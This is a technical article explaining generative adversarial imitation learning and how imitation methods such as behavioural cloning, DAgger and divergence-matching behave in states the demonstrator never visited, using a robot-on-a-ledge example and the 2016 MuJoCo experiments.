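# Generative adversarial imitation learning and its safety in states the demonstrator never visited

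## Imitation, occupancy measures and what counts as an unvisited state

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of someone performing it. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate easily but struggle to write down as rules. The demonstrator, who may be a person, a program or another trained system, is called the expert, and the system that copies is called the learner. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), the learner trains against a classifier that is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Recorded examples cover only some of the situations that can arise, and a learner acting on its own may reach others, where the demonstrations give no guidance. The results may be harmless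 or disastrous.

### A robot on a ledge

A robot walks along a narrow ledge. Its situation at each step is its state, and it has four possible states: the middle of the ledge, the outer edge, a recess in the inner wall, and the ground below. At each step it either goes straight ahead or steps inward, and transition probabilities determine its next state. Going straight from the middle keeps it in the middle with probability 0.9 and makes it slip to the edge with probability 0.1. Going straight from the edge makes it fall to the ground. A step inward takes it from the edge to the middle, or from the middle into the recess, where it is safe and either action leads back out. The ground is an absorbing state because the robot cannot leave it. A system of this kind, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, is called a Markov decision process.

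A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The expert on this ledge goes straight in the middle and steps inward at the edge, so it never falls. Suppose each step on the ledge earns a reward of 1. One can add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, or let the process run forever and discount later rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps from the start by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the expert collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so discounting at this rate works much like a horizon of ten steps.

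The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state taking each action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability that it is in state s at step t. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to 1. Ho and Ermon leave it out, but *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation methods by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), includes it.

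For the expert on the ledge one could work through the sum term by term. It starts in the middle with certainty, is there at the next step with probability 0.9, and at the step after that with probability 0.91 (0.81 for not slipping at all, plus 0.10 for slipping and coming back). A shorter way uses the fact that the time spent in a state must equal what starts there plus what flows in. Write m for the middle and e for the edge:

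e = 0.9 × 0.1 × m

m = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × m + e)

The solution is m ≈ 0.917 and e ≈ 0.083. The expert takes only one action in each of these states, so these are also the occupancies of the pairs (middle, straight) and (edge, inward). Every other pair has occupancy zero.

Occupancy measures are useful for imitation for two reasons. First, a policy's expected total reward is the occupancy-weighted average of the reward, divided by (1 − γ), so a learner with the expert's occupancy measure gets the same expected total reward as the expert under any reward function, even one nobody has written down. Second, Ho and Ermon note that dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s recovers the policy. This division fails in states the policy never visits, because the sum there is zero. Two policies that differ only in states neither visits have identical occupancy measures, so even a perfect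 match with the expert doesn't determine what the learner would do in those states.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct answers. For a small number of states, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) give an explicit form of the best fit in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*. In a recorded state, the policy chooses each action as often as the expert did there, and in any other state it chooses uniformly at random.

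Suppose the learner on the ledge has one demonstration of ten steps. With probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, the expert never slipped, and the demonstration contains only the middle. The cloned policy then correctly goes straight in the middle, but at the edge it chooses between two actions with equal probability. Solving the flow equations again, now with an outflow to the ground, gives the last column below.

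| State | Expert | One demonstration without a slip | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.917 | 1 | 0.669 |
| Edge | 0.083 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Recess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ground | 0 | 0 | 0.271 |

The cloned policy would act differently from the expert in only about 4 per cent of the expert's time (half of 0.083). Yet it spends 27 per cent of its discounted time on the ground, and its imitation gap, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, is 2.7 out of 10. At the edge, a neural network would extrapolate an action from the states it knows rather than toss a coin, and nothing in its training would check whether that action was good.

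Researchers call this disproportion between small errors and large losses compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced it to the learner's influence on its own future inputs and derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon H. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result for costs between 0 and 1 per step. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. They add that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems.

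The expected number of mistakes can grow with roughly the square of the horizon because one error can cause many later ones. A policy that errs with probability 0.001 per step in familiar states would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step episode if its errors were independent, as in ordinary prediction. If its first error instead leads to states where every later action is also wrong, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the horizon doubles the average to 0.2 in the first case but nearly quadruples it to 18.8 in the second.

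Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes the same problem in a racing video game, where a learner maps screen images to steering angles. A small steering error moves the car off the centre line, the next image looks unlike most of the training images, and the learner makes a worse error, until the car leaves the road. Neither overfitting nor a shortage of data explains the failure, because error on held-out recordings was close to training error and the cloned driver still failed three or four times per lap however much data it had. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a variant in which the learner's inputs include its own last action. Human drivers who are braking usually continue to brake, so the previous action predicts the next one very well in recorded data. A learner that has picked up this pattern keeps braking after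 it brakes once by mistake.

All of this concerns the worst case, and cloning often does better. Spencer and colleagues point out that cloning recovers the expert's policy when data is plentiful and the policy class contains that policy. They argue that the commonly used benchmarks were easy in this way, and found that plain cloning did very well on them. The racing result need not conflict with this. The steering model there was linear, which was good enough to drive with but presumably could not match the driver exactly, so some error would have remained however much data was used.

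### Asking the expert again

When the learner reaches states where it doesn't know what to do, an obvious remedy is to ask the expert. Ross and colleagues developed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) that does this. The expert first performs the task, and the learner clones the expert's behaviour. The cloned policy then takes control, and the expert records what it would have done in each state the policy reaches. The learner retrains on these labels together with the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In Bagnell's account of the racing game, DAgger quickly reduced failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of labelled examples as cloning.

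The guarantee for DAgger replaces H²ε with uHε plus a constant, where ε is now the error on the states that the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only linearly with the horizon. Otherwise u may be as large as H, which makes the growth quadratic again. The ledge is such a case, since one step straight ahead at the edge forfeits the rest of the episode. DAgger would still help there, because a single visit to the edge yields the label "inward", and the learner no longer has to choose at random. But during that visit a half-trained policy controls the robot while the expert only supplies the label, so the robot may well fall.

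In one variant, HG-DAgger, a human supervisor takes over whenever the system enters an unsafe state and hands control back once it is safe again (*Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, 2026). Another, DART, leaves the expert in control throughout and adds noise to the expert's actions, so that the recordings include recoveries from small deviations. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) observes that such methods all need further interaction with the environment and further supervision.

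Many settings cannot supply these. Spencer and colleagues note that a human labeller has to give fast corrections without feeling their effect on the machine, which is mentally demanding, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* adds that constant switching between policy and human makes the controlled system oscillate. Labelling by a program can be slow. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats problems in which the expert has to solve an optimisation problem again at every decision. DAgger is a more natural fit where the expert is a trained policy that can label states on request, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to agents built on language models. Often, though, only recordings of the expert are available. Ho and Ermon work under that restriction, letting their learner act in the environment without limit but not query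 the expert.

### Which states are unvisited, and by whom

The third column of the table has three zeros, which arise for two different reasons. The recess and the ground lie outside the expert's support, meaning the expert reaches them with probability zero, so no number of demonstrations will contain them. The expert does visit the edge, spending 8 per cent of its discounted time there, but the one short recording happened to miss it. The probability that five recordings of the same length would all miss it is below 1 per cent.

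Spencer and colleagues capture this difference with the ratio of the learner's probability of being in a state to the expert's. For the cloned policy on the ledge, the ratio is about 0.73 in the middle and at the edge, and infinite on the ground. They show that if the ratio stays below some constant in every state, a learner with access to a simulator can keep its extra cost linear in the horizon without querying the expert again. They consider further access to the expert unavoidable where the ratio is infinite and the learner cannot reproduce the expert exactly.

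A state can also be unvisited by the finished policy even though the learner reached it during training. A robot that practises by trial and error may step off the ledge dozens of times before it settles on a policy that never does. Those falls don't appear in the final policy's occupancy measure, and testing that policy wouldn't reveal them. States reached only during training may lie outside the expert's support, as the ground does, or may just be missing from the recordings. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes this kind of practice as the main attraction of interactive methods, since a learner that sees the consequences of its own mistakes can learn to recover from them. In a simulator the falls only use computing time, but on a real ledge each one is an accident.

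A state can be unvisited in any of these senses without being dangerous. The recess is the safest place on the cliff, and the expert avoids it only because going there would lose time. The edge is on the expert's usual route, even though it is the only place where a wrong action is fatal. A rule that kept the robot to recorded states would forbid the recess as well as the ground. Ho and Ermon raise a version of this problem for large environments, where most entries of the empirical occupancy (the occupancy measure estimated from the recordings) are exactly zero. Matching it exactly would bar the learner from those state-action pairs "simply due to lack of data".

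Safety therefore depends on two separate things: how often the learner enters an unvisited state, and what it does there. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that a bound on the probability of entering a state absent from the dataset is enough to bound the learner's loss. This is convenient because it requires no knowledge of how the learner behaves in such states, but it can be very pessimistic for the same reason. Over ten steps, the cloned policy on the ledge has a 61 per cent probability of reaching the edge at least once, and a 32 per cent probability of being on the ground by the last step. A clone that extrapolated "inward" would reach the edge just as often, as the expert does, but would never fall. Once the learner is on the ground, no action makes any difference, so the only protection is to avoid getting there.

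## The 2016 algorithm and its tests on simulated robots

Behavioural cloning fits the learner's actions one at a time, in the states the expert recorded. GAIL comes from apprenticeship learning, in which the learner acts in the environment and an algorithm compares the results over whole episodes with the expert's. The first such algorithms compared a few quantities that an engineer had chosen. Ho and Ermon found a practical way to compare entire occupancy measures.

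### Matching a few chosen features

People who drive well usually cannot write down a reward function for driving well, but they can list what it should depend on, such as collisions, the choice of lane and the distance to the car ahead. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on such lists. Each item is a feature φᵢ(s), a number between 0 and 1 for every state, and they assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights wᵢ. A policy's expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations:

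μᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φᵢ(sₜ) ]

If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, and the absolute values of the reward weights add up to at most 1, then the learner's total reward differs from the expert's by at most ε. This holds for any such weights, so the learner can do about as well as the expert without finding out what the expert was trying to achieve.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy to maximise the resulting reward by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, or by calculation if the environment is fully known. The new policy joins the list, and the algorithm stops once the margin falls below ε. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the search for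 weights as training a classifier to tell the expert from the learner, and the next policy as an attempt to pass for the expert. GAIL has the same structure, with a neural network as the classifier.

The number of demonstrations needed for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which is a large advantage when the recordings miss most states. On a 128-by-128 grid, their method came close to the expert with far fewer demonstrations than a learner that, like the cloned policy on the ledge, copied the expert in recorded states and acted at random elsewhere.

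They also tested the algorithm on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm generated candidate policies for each style, and they picked one by inspection. The careful demonstrator never hit another car, and the policy trained on that recording was in collision about 0.01 per cent of the time. The demonstrator who tried to hit as many cars as possible was in collision 11.7 per cent of the time, and the learner 13.3 per cent. Both results depend on the list of features including the distance to the nearest car. The algorithm would not have compared the learner with the demonstrator on a hazard that the engineer had left off the list. Even with the right list, the match was only approximate. The careful demonstrator never left the road on the left-hand side, but the learner spent 0.04 per cent of its time there.

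A learner that matches the expert's totals also copies the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoided this by assuming that the engineer knows which features are good and which are bad. They framed the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the feature weights under which the learner does worst relative to the expert. In their driving simulator, an expert who was trying to crash had 2.23 collisions per second. The earlier algorithm had the same rate, while theirs had no collisions.

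They also proposed a way to handle poorly recorded parts of the environment. If the engineer doesn't know the transition probabilities, the algorithm estimates them from the demonstrations, but only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often. It assumes that every other pair leads to a "dead state". For the robot on the ledge, the algorithm would then treat a step into the recess the same as a step over the edge. This is safe as long as the frequently recorded pairs are enough to do the task, but it rules out every unrecorded alternative, good or bad.

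### From features to occupancy measures

In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) treated the occupancies as the unknowns. Their constraints are the balance equations used for the ledge, and they proved that any non-negative numbers satisfying these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. This turned apprenticeship learning into a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. On a 256 by 256 grid, this method took 589 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95 per cent of the expert's, while the fastest version of the game-based algorithm took 1,470 seconds.

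Syed and colleagues also mention an extreme case that leads directly to GAIL, in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) accordingly treats both earlier algorithms as ways of bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, with different measures of distance.

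Choosing how many features to use is difficult. A short list keeps the problem manageable in large environments, but Ho and Ermon point out that the learner may fail to imitate the expert if no weighted sum of the listed features explains the expert's behaviour. Using one feature per state-action pair leaves nothing out, but it makes the problem far too large, and a finite set of recordings cannot supply all the values.

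### Deriving the objective

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They begin with inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding a cost function c(s, a) that explains an expert's behaviour. They allow every possible cost function and add a convex penalty ψ(c), called a regulariser, to prevent overfitting:

max over c of: −ψ(c) + [ min over π of: −H(π) + E_π[c] ] − E_E[c]

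E_π[c] is the expected total cost of policy π, and E_E[c] is the expert's. H(π) is the causal entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. The formula picks out a cost function under which the expert does much better than the best competing policy, with competing policies given some credit for randomness. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that cost function would then produce the imitating policy. Doing this directly is slow, because every candidate cost function requires a full round of reinforcement learning.

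The derivation removes the need for the intermediate step. First, the expected cost of a policy is the occupancy-weighted sum of c (up to the constant factor 1 − γ), so the inner minimisation can run over occupancy measures in place of policies. Second, the set of occupancy measures is convex, since linear equations define it, and −H is a convex function of ρ. Under these conditions a minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places without affecting the solution. Third, with the minimisation now on the outside, the terms that involve c are

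max over c of: Σ (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) · c(s, a) − ψ(c)

This expression is the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*, and it depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. The whole problem therefore becomes

min over π of: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is the same as looking for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where the regulariser determines what "close" means. The cost function is the dual variable of this matching problem and weights the mismatches between the two occupancy measures.

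If ψ is constant, the costs can rise without limit. The cloned policy on the ledge spends 27.1 per cent of its time on the ground, where the expert spends none, so a cost of 1,000 there adds 271 to the objective and a cost of a million adds 271,000. Only a policy that matches the expert exactly avoids an infinite penalty. If ψ is zero for weighted sums of a few features (within a limit on the weights) and infinite for all other costs, the result is apprenticeship learning with an entropy term.

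For GAIL, Ho and Ermon chose a regulariser that allows any cost function with negative values everywhere. It averages the quantity −c − log(1 − eᶜ) over the expert's state-action pairs. This quantity is smallest at c = −log 2, or about −0.69. It grows without limit as c approaches zero, and roughly in proportion to −c when c is very negative. Inserting the regulariser into the maximisation above and cancelling terms leaves, for each state-action pair,

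ρ_π · c + ρ_E · log(1 − eᶜ)

Because c is negative, eᶜ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. Calling it D(s, a) gives

max over D of: E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_E[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

This is the standard objective for training a classifier to tell two sources of data apart, where D is the probability it assigns to "learner". The best possible classifier has D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), and the corresponding cost is log D. With that D, the objective equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. Ho and Ermon define this divergence as the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, from the learner's distribution and from the expert's to the midpoint between them. It is zero only when the two are identical. GAIL therefore minimises

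D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Recent work still describes the method in this form, for example *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026). An appendix by Ho and Ermon shows that other classification losses lead to other f-divergences, which treat unvisited states differently.

As an example, the table gives the best discriminator between the cloned policy on the ledge and the true expert, along with the resulting costs.

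| State and action | Cloned policy | Expert | Best D | Cost, log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight | 0.669 | 0.917 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Edge, inward | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.27 | −1.32 |
| Edge, straight | 0.030 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ground, either action | 0.271 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle, inward | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | undetermined |
| Recess, either action | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | undetermined |

Zero is the highest possible cost, so the learner can lower its cost by stepping inward at the edge more often. This changes its occupancy measure, which changes the best D. The learner's occupancy measure matches the demonstrator's when the best D is one half for every state-action pair that either of them visits.

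### Training by turns

In a real task nobody can compute these occupancies, so Ho and Ermon represent the policy and the discriminator by neural networks and train them alternately. One iteration has three steps:

1. The current policy runs in the environment and produces a batch of state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator's weights move slightly, so that D rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the expert's.
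3. The policy's weights move so that actions with a lower future cost become more likely, where the future cost of an action is the discounted sum of log D over everything that follows it.

The third step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Without this limit, noise in the estimated costs could cause a large, harmful change in the policy.

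Unlike cloning, GAIL trains the policy to minimize the sum of future costs. A small steering error adds little to this sum if the car soon returns to states the expert visits, but a lot if it leads to a stretch of driving that the discriminator easily identifies as the learner's. Training therefore favors a policy that recovers from its mistakes, even though no demonstration contains a recovery. GAIL took the idea of training one network to fool another from generative adversarial networks, which researchers had used to produce realistic images. Burnwal and colleagues describe later adversarial imitation methods as extensions of GAIL.

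### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill. In the other six, the MuJoCo physics simulator modelled a robot arm (Reacher) and five walking or running bodies, the largest of which was a humanoid with 17 control inputs and observations of 376 numbers. Ho and Ermon trained the expert policies with TRPO on each task's true cost function. Each demonstration was a trajectory of about 50 state-action pairs, and the learners received 1 to 25 of these, or 80 to 240 for the humanoid.

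The tests compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two feature-matching algorithms, one based on the work of Abbeel and Ng and the other on that of Syed and Schapire. All policies had the same network architecture. The table shows average total rewards for some of the settings, with GAIL at λ = 0.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
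| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On a scale where the random policy scores 0 per cent and the expert 100, GAIL reached at least 70 per cent in almost every setting. Its advantage was largest on the humanoid, where it matched the expert with 80 demonstrations, while cloning stayed below 60 per cent even with 240. The feature-matching methods did well on some tasks, but both scored below the random policy on Ant.

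Reacher was the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random, and cloning did much better. Adding an entropy term with λ = 0.001 raised GAIL's average to −32.4, still far behind cloning. Ho and Ermon don't explain the result. One plausible reason is that a robot arm reaching for a target can't fall over, so errors compound less and cloning loses its main disadvantage.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the table suggests. For the three classic tasks and Reacher, the averages cover seven training runs from different random starting weights. For the walking robots, they cover 50 trajectories, apparently from a single trained policy per setting. Cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and 1,599 with 25, which is hard to explain except by large differences between training runs. According to the text, GAIL always beat all three baselines on the classic tasks,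 but in the appendix figures feature matching scored slightly higher in a few settings, by margins much smaller than the spread. Neither problem undermines the main result, since GAIL outperformed cloning on the humanoid at all three dataset sizes.

The algorithm needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the simulator. For HalfCheetah, it had about 200 recorded state-action pairs and generated 25 million of its own during training. For the humanoid, it generated 75 million. Ho and Ermon note that these amounts are comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost function.

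The experiments measured only total reward and did not count falls or other visits to unsafe states, which averages can hide. With four demonstrations, GAIL's score on Walker was 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. A robot would produce both numbers if it scored about 6,540, close to the expert's average, in three episodes out of four and collapsed immediately in the fourth. A robot with a wide range of mediocre episodes would also produce them. The earlier driving experiments were much simpler, but they reported collisions and departures from the road, so they are more informative about safety in this respect.

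### What a perfect match leaves open

Ho and Ermon claim that only one policy has a given occupancy measure, citing the theorem by Syed and colleagues. If that were true without exception, a learner trained until its occupancy measure equaled the expert's would act exactly as the expert does in every state.

The theorem recovers the policy as π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the sum of ρ(s, a) over all actions. Its proof also divides by ρ(s). In a state the policy never visits, the quotient is 0/0, so the policy is unique only in states with positive occupancy. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) gives the same formula for long-run averages and explicitly calls the policy "arbitrary" where the denominator is zero. A proof in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same freedom to replace a policy's actions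 in all the zero-occupancy states and shows that the occupancy measure stays the same.

The exception is harmless for the 2016 derivation, because equal occupancy measures still mean equal expected total rewards. It matters when the conditions change.

A hypothetical shelf lies just below the ledge, and the robot reaches it only if a gust of wind blows it there. From the shelf, the robot can climb back up or step off. There was no wind during the demonstrations or the training, so a learner that would climb back and a learner that would step off have the same occupancy measure, the same divergence of zero and the same test results. The objective therefore doesn't favour the learner that would climb back. If the robot is then used where a gust strikes with probability 0.01 at each step, the learner that would step off has a 63 per cent chance of being blown onto the shelf, and so of stepping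 off it, within 100 steps.

Entropy looks as if it could break the tie, because it rewards random choices over deterministic ones. But the causal entropy is itself an average over the states the policy visits:

H(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · Σₛ ρ(s) · [entropy of the policy's choice in s]

The shelf has ρ(s) = 0, so its term in the entropy bonus is zero whatever the policy does there. The bonus is the same whether the learner would always climb, always step off, or choose between the two at random.

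A positive λ does affect states the learner could reach by its own actions. When a policy is nearly deterministic, adding a little randomness raises the entropy term by more than it raises the divergence. The optimal policy therefore occasionally tries every action in each state it visits, so it no longer matches a deterministic expert exactly. On the ledge, it would sometimes walk straight on at the edge. States the learner previously never visited then have positive occupancy, so the objective determines the best behaviour in them. The objective still doesn't determine behaviour on the shelf, because no action leads there. In the experiments, Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 for every task except Reacher.

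A neural network always outputs some action, even in states where the objective doesn't favour any action. On the shelf, the action would depend on the network's starting weights, how it generalises from similar states, and anything it retained from states visited earlier in training. The action might well be right, but a test under the training conditions could not show whether it was, because it would never put the robot on the shelf.

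### Why exact matching to recordings fails

The learner has only an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure from recordings, not the true measure assumed so far. Ho and Ermon warn that matching this estimate exactly would forbid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. It would also impose one constraint for every state-action pair, which is far too many to solve for.

On the ledge, an exact match can be impossible. In the demonstration without a slip, the robot stays in the middle and always goes straight. No policy can reproduce this, because going straight leads to the edge with probability 0.1 at each step. The robot could avoid the edge by stepping into the recess whenever it is in the middle, but this would not match the demonstration either, which contains neither that action nor the recess.

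For these reasons Ho and Ermon replaced the hard constraint with a divergence that penalises mismatches smoothly. On the ledge, with λ = 0 and the same single recording, the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls steadily as the learner spends a larger share of its time going straight in the middle. The policy that maximises this share goes straight in the middle and steps inward at the edge, exactly as the expert does, so its imitation gap is zero. Cloning from the same recording lost 2.7 out of 10.

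The discriminator only partly explains this success. The recording contains neither the edge nor the ground, so the optimal D is 1 in both states, including for both actions at the edge. The learner chooses correctly because one action returns it to the recorded state a step later and the other never does. It can only learn this by acting in the environment, which includes stepping off the edge during training. An algorithm that sent every rarely recorded state-action pair to a dead state would have no reason to prefer either action at the edge. The result also depends on the way back to the recorded state being safe. If the quickest way back were a risky jump, the learner could prefer the jump under the same objective.

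The relaxed objective has a further problem when states are continuous, because two finite samples of positions and velocities will almost never have a point in common. An unrestricted classifier could therefore separate the learner's pairs from the expert's perfectly, however good the learner was, and give every action the same penalty. GAIL still learns because its discriminator is a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units in the 2016 experiments, and changes only a little in each iteration. Such a network gives similar values to similar states, so the learner gets credit for coming close to the recordings.

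How GAIL handles states missing from the demonstrations depends heavily on how the network generalises between states, which the derivation doesn't specify. For the humanoid, the smallest dataset had about 4,000 points in 393 dimensions (376 for the observation and 17 for the action). GAIL's high scores there indicate that the network generalised well enough in the states that the trained policy visited most. They are only weak evidence about states it visited once in a thousand episodes, because each score is an average over just 50 episodes.

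## An obstacle passed on either side: how the choice of divergence treats unvisited states

Ho and Ermon's regulariser leads to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, and other regularisers lead to other divergences. The choice hardly matters if the learner can match the expert exactly, because every divergence is then zero. Otherwise, the divergence determines which errors the learner makes, including how much time it spends in states the expert never visits.

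### A driver who passes on both sides

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, consider an expert who drives around an obstacle, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Both routes are safe, and the expert prefers neither. The distribution of the expert's actions has two separate peaks, which statisticians call modes. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) defines demonstrations as multimodal when the expert's actions in a state fall into a few well-separated sets, each a valid strategy.

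Suppose the expert steers 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. The learner draws its steering angle from a bell curve whose centre it can move but whose width is fixed. Behavioural cloning centres the curve on the mean of the recorded angles, because that makes those angles most probable. The mean is zero, so the learner drives straight at the obstacle. More demonstrations don't help, because their mean is also zero. The expert visits the state in front of the obstacle, but the learner takes an action there that the expert never takes, and that action leads to states the expert never visits.

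A more flexible learner need not average the two routes. Diffusion and flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through many small adjustments, can represent several separate peaks in the distribution of actions. But *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that such policies, when trained by cloning, often concentrate on a single mode for each observation, because the dataset pairs each observation with only one. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024), Chang, Huang and colleagues train a weighted ensemble of policies and pick one member at the start of each episode. An equally weighted ensemble of one policy that always goes left and one that always goes right would match the driver exactly. The choice of divergence matters for learners that cannot represent both routes.

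### The cost of time outside the expert's support

Ke and colleagues describe imitation as the minimisation of an f-divergence. With p for the expert's occupancy measure and q for the learner's, an f-divergence is

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(x) · f( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over state-action pairs x, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Each choice of f gives a different divergence. If the expert never visits a pair, p(x) is zero, so the ratio is zero and the pair contributes q(x) · f(0). If the learner spends a share δ of its time on such pairs, they together add δ · f(0) to the divergence.

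This is not the whole cost. The learner has only 1 − δ of its time left for the pairs the expert does visit, so it must fall short somewhere among them. Merging pairs into larger groups can never increase an f-divergence, as an inequality in the appendix by Ke and colleagues shows. Merging everything into two groups, inside and outside the expert's support, gives a lower bound:

D_f(p, q) ≥ δ · f(0) + (1 − δ) · f( 1 / (1 − δ) )

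The learner reaches this bound if it divides its remaining time in the same proportions as the expert. The table gives the bound for a learner that spends 1 per cent of its time outside the support, using Ho and Ermon's convention for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Divergence | f(u) | f(0) | Lower bound at δ = 0.01 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ · \|u − 1\| | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
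| Forward KL | u log u | 0 | 0.01005 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 0.693 | 0.00696 | 1.386 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Under forward KL, f(0) is zero, so time outside the demonstrator's support adds nothing directly, and the whole penalty comes from the learner spending less time inside it. Reverse KL is infinite if the learner has any chance of leaving the support. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon add a small, finite penalty, which the learner can offset by reducing other errors.

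The Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises crashes so lightly that GAIL's objective can score a learner that crashes better than one that never does. A learner that never crashes but goes left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent has a divergence of 0.0101 from a driver who goes left and right equally often. A learner that crashes 1 per cent of the time and otherwise divides the sides equally has a divergence of only 0.0070, so it scores better, even though the first learner's uneven split is harmless.

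Ke and colleagues also connect total variation with DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. They show that DAgger's training loss leads to an upper bound on the total variation distance between trajectories, and they use this to explain a known failure. Suppose the expert stays on a race track, while the learner drifts off it with its first action and then does exactly what the expert would do in each off-track state. If the episode has 100 actions, the learner's error rate is 1 per cent, yet it spends almost the whole episode off the track.

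### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

The obstacle can be reduced to a choice between two imperfect policies. A mixed policy goes left 45 per cent of the time, goes right 45 per cent and hits the obstacle 10 per cent. A left-only policy always goes left and never crashes. The expert goes left or right half the time each. The formula above gives these divergences from the expert:

| Divergence | Mixed policy (10% crashes) | Left-only policy (no crashes) | Lower for |
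|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.50 | mixed |
| Forward KL | 0.105 | infinite | mixed |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.072 | 0.432 | mixed |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.693 | left-only |

Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the expert's distribution, so it is infinite for a learner that omits anything the expert does. Researchers call this mode-covering. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the outcome as a learned distribution whose support contains that of the demonstrations. The learned support can also contain much more, including the obstacle. Reverse KL averages over the learner's own distribution, so it is infinite for a learner that leaves the expert's support. It is called mode-seeking because a learner can omit one of the expert's routes with only a modest penalty.

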